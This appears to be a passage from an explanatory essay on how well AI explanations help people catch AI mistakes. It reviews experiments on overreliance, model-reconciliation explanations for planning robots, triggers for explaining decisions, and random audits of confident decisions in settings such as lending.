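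Higher stakes also reduced overreliance. Participants accepted fewer wrong exits from the AI when each correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them 1 cent. If the AI is wrong a fifth of the time, a reliable check is worth an average of 10 cents at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower. The comparison combined people with and without explanations, so it shows that higher stakes make people more careful, but not that explanations help more when the stakes are high.

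In the last study, people gave up more pay for explanations in medium mazes than in easy ones, and more for highlighted paths than for written explanations. People therefore seem to want explanations most when they save effort.

The maze explanations made mistakes unusually easy to see, because anyone could spot a line crossing a wall. A list of the factors behind a loan refusal rarely makes a mistake so obvious. If a clerk had mistyped an applicant's income as too low, for example, a loan officer would see nothing odd in a list that included low income.

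The cost-benefit account also implies that people will check less as systems improve. If an AI's error rate falls from 20 to 2 per cent, the expected gain from checking falls to a tenth of what it was, and people may then accept nearly all of its remaining mistakes.

### Recent experiments

A result in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) fits the account well. In the experiment, 208 people assessed eight factual claims with the help of a language model's verdicts, half of which were wrong. They decided whether to use each verdict or do more research, and they could open two evidence documents on the same screen. About 64 per cent opened both documents for every claim, whereas people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues opened a source about a quarter of the time. Warren and colleagues think one reason was that the evidence was on the screen and not behind a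 link.

Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the model's uncertainty. They rated these explanations as helpful, but the explanations had no detectable effect on how often people used right or wrong verdicts. The explanations did seem to replace some reading, since 55 to 57 per cent of people with an explanation opened everything, compared with 83 per cent of those without one.

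*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75 per cent of the time. Explanations raised the share of correct judgements by about three percentage points. With explanations, people followed right advice more often (75 per cent of the time, against 70 without) but rejected wrong advice about as often (38 per cent, against 40). The gain therefore came from agreeing more with a system that was usually right. Even the most accurate group got only 67 per cent of judgements right, less than the 75 per cent they would have got by always following the advice.

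Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the written specifications. People followed the overall advice more when the verdicts matched, although the researchers had arranged the cases so that a match was unrelated to accuracy. When the verdicts conflicted, people's decisions did not change. This did no harm in the experiment, because conflict there did not indicate error, but it suggests that a warning sign may not be enough to make people act.

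People can also prefer explanations that make mistakes harder to find. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) planted errors in GPT-5's written reasoning and showed it to 50 people in six formats. Participants liked formats that set out a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at finding the errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. They also mistook correct reasoning for errors more often in the formats they preferred. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found long reasoning repetitive and hard to follow, and some searched the web to check individual steps. A complete record of a model's reasoning may therefore take more effort to check than most readers will make.

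Explanations may work better when people learn the right answers afterwards. A meta-analysis of 74 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed those studies. When people got explanations but never learned the right answers, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31 standard deviations. When people got explanations and learned the right answers, they did better by 0.30, though the uncertainty range included zero. Only ten of the 74 studies gave such feedback, and none assigned it at random, so other differences between the studies may be responsible.

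If explanations depend on feedback to be useful, lending is a difficult case. A loan officer learns months or years later whether a borrower repaid, and usually never learns whether an applicant she refused would have repaid.

None of these experiments tests incompleteness, because each one scores answers against a key that is assumed to be complete. To test it, researchers would have to give people a system that scores well on a target that leaves out something important, and see whether explanations help them notice the omission.

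### Correcting what the user believes

Since people ignore many explanations, and explanations can mislead them, designers have looked for ways to make a system explain only some of its decisions. The most developed method comes from automated planning, in which software finds the most efficient sequence of actions for reaching a goal. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) starts from the idea that a robot and its user may have different models of the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires and does.

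The robot chooses the cheapest plan in its own model. The plan needs an explanation when it is not the cheapest in the user's model, that is, when

C(π, M_H) > C*(M_H)

Here π is the robot's plan, M_H is the user's model, C(π, M_H) is the plan's cost if that model were right, and C*(M_H) is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. A plan that looks impossible to the user has infinite cost. The explanation is the smallest set of corrections to the user's model that gives the robot's plan the lowest cost.

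The paper's example is a robot called Fetch, which must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. To carry a block across a room, the robot picks it up, tucks its arm, moves and puts the block down. The user doesn't know about either requirement and wonders why the robot tucked its arm. If the best plan is the one with the fewest actions, the possible corrections compare as follows.

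| What the user believes about moving | Cheapest plan in her model | How the robot's plan looks to her |
|---|---|---|
| It has no special requirements | Pick up, move, put down | One step too long |
| The torso must be low | Pick up, crouch, move, put down | Impossible, since she doesn't know that tucking lowers the torso |
| The arm must be tucked | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | The cheapest plan |

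The robot therefore tells her only that its arm must be tucked before it moves. The software finds this explanation by starting from her model and searching through possible corrections until the plan makes sense.

A minimal explanation can fail once the user learns more about the robot's model. For example, if she learns that the torso must also be low, she will think the robot should have crouched. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if learning more about the model cannot undo it. The robot could make this explanation monotonic just by adding that tucking the arm lowers the torso.

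There may be more than one smallest correction, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users value some corrections more than others that are equivalent in theory. More seriously, the method assumes that the software already has the user's model. A kitchen robot might learn what one household expects, but a bank cannot easily learn what each applicant expects. The method also assumes that the user can work out the best plan as well as the software can.

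Model reconciliation gives a precise account of when surprise should trigger an explanation, but it treats the robot's model as correct. If a delivery robot takes a detour because its map wrongly shows a bridge as closed, it will tell the user that the bridge is closed. She may believe it and stop objecting. Chakraborti and colleagues do let the user dispute the explanation and correct the robot, but here she would have to know that the bridge is open.

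### Simpler triggers

A system can also respond to signs of surprise without modeling anyone's beliefs. In an example from Sadeghi and colleagues, Bob switches on his dishwasher at 7 p.m., but his smart home keeps it off because he once set a rule to save electricity at peak times. The software can easily detect that it has overridden an order and remind him of the rule. Credit law's requirement to explain refusals works in much the same way, since a refusal is just as easy to detect.

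Another option is to explain a decision when the system's confidence is low. In *Less or More*, Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues (2025) tested this with 44 people and a simulated smartwatch that recommended actions such as opening an app. They estimated confidence by asking a language model how sure it was and comparing several of its answers to the same prompt. The watch showed an explanation automatically when confidence was low, and otherwise only if the user asked. This improved people's opinion of the AI less than always showing the same kind of explanation, and some participants disliked the effort of asking. The results do not show which version made mistakes easier to catch.

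A system could also explain its decision when an input is unlike those in its training data. A lender might flag an applicant whose income comes from a source that rarely appears in its records. This rule would miss mistakes the system learned from ordinary cases. The pneumonia model's training data, for instance, included enough patients with asthma that another one would probably not have counted as unusual.

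Explanation on request lets the user choose what needs explaining. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) applies this to planning. The user asks why the plan does one thing and not another, and the software turns her question into a constraint, such as "don't tuck the arm", and plans again so that she can compare the two plans. Because her question names the alternative, the software does not have to infer what she expected.

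But people have to realise that they need to ask. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for 66 people to get help with sliding-block puzzles: pressing a button, or setting a timer that brought help after a period of inactivity. Performance was similar, but people had a better opinion of the AI when they used the timer. The AI made moves for them without explaining anything, so this is only indirect evidence about explanations. A timer also wouldn't help someone who confidently carries on with a wrong answer.

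### The mistake that surprises nobody

| Trigger | Mistakes it misses |
|---|---|
| The plan is not what the user would expect | Those the user expects or shares |
| The system overrides an order or refuses a request | Wrong approvals |
| Low confidence | Those made with high confidence |
| Unfamiliar input | Those learned from ordinary cases |
| The user asks | Those the user has no reason to question |

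The hardest mistakes to catch are those the system makes confidently, in ordinary cases, when its decision matches what the user expected. Such mistakes need not be rare, even if the system's confidence is perfectly accurate. Suppose a system makes 900 decisions with 95 per cent confidence and 100 with 60 per cent confidence. It will make about 45 mistakes in the first group and 40 in the second. If it explains only decisions made with less than 80 per cent confidence, it will leave the 45 unexplained, which is more than half of its mistakes. If users are surprised by a third of those 45 and ask about them, no one will look at an explanation for the other 30.

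Explaining every AI decision would not remove the problem. People spent less time on their final choice when the AI agreed with them, and most participants in Kim and colleagues' study accepted wrong answers that came with consistent explanations.

A bank could instead pick some decisions at random and have someone examine them closely. If it examined 90 of the 900 confident decisions, it could expect to find four or five mistakes, enough to suggest that there are many more. The examiner would need information that the system did not have, such as the applicant's payslips.

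Even random checks can fail if the examiner judges decisions by the target the system was trained on. An examiner who checked the pneumonia model against the old hospital records would have marked its predictions for patients with asthma as correct.
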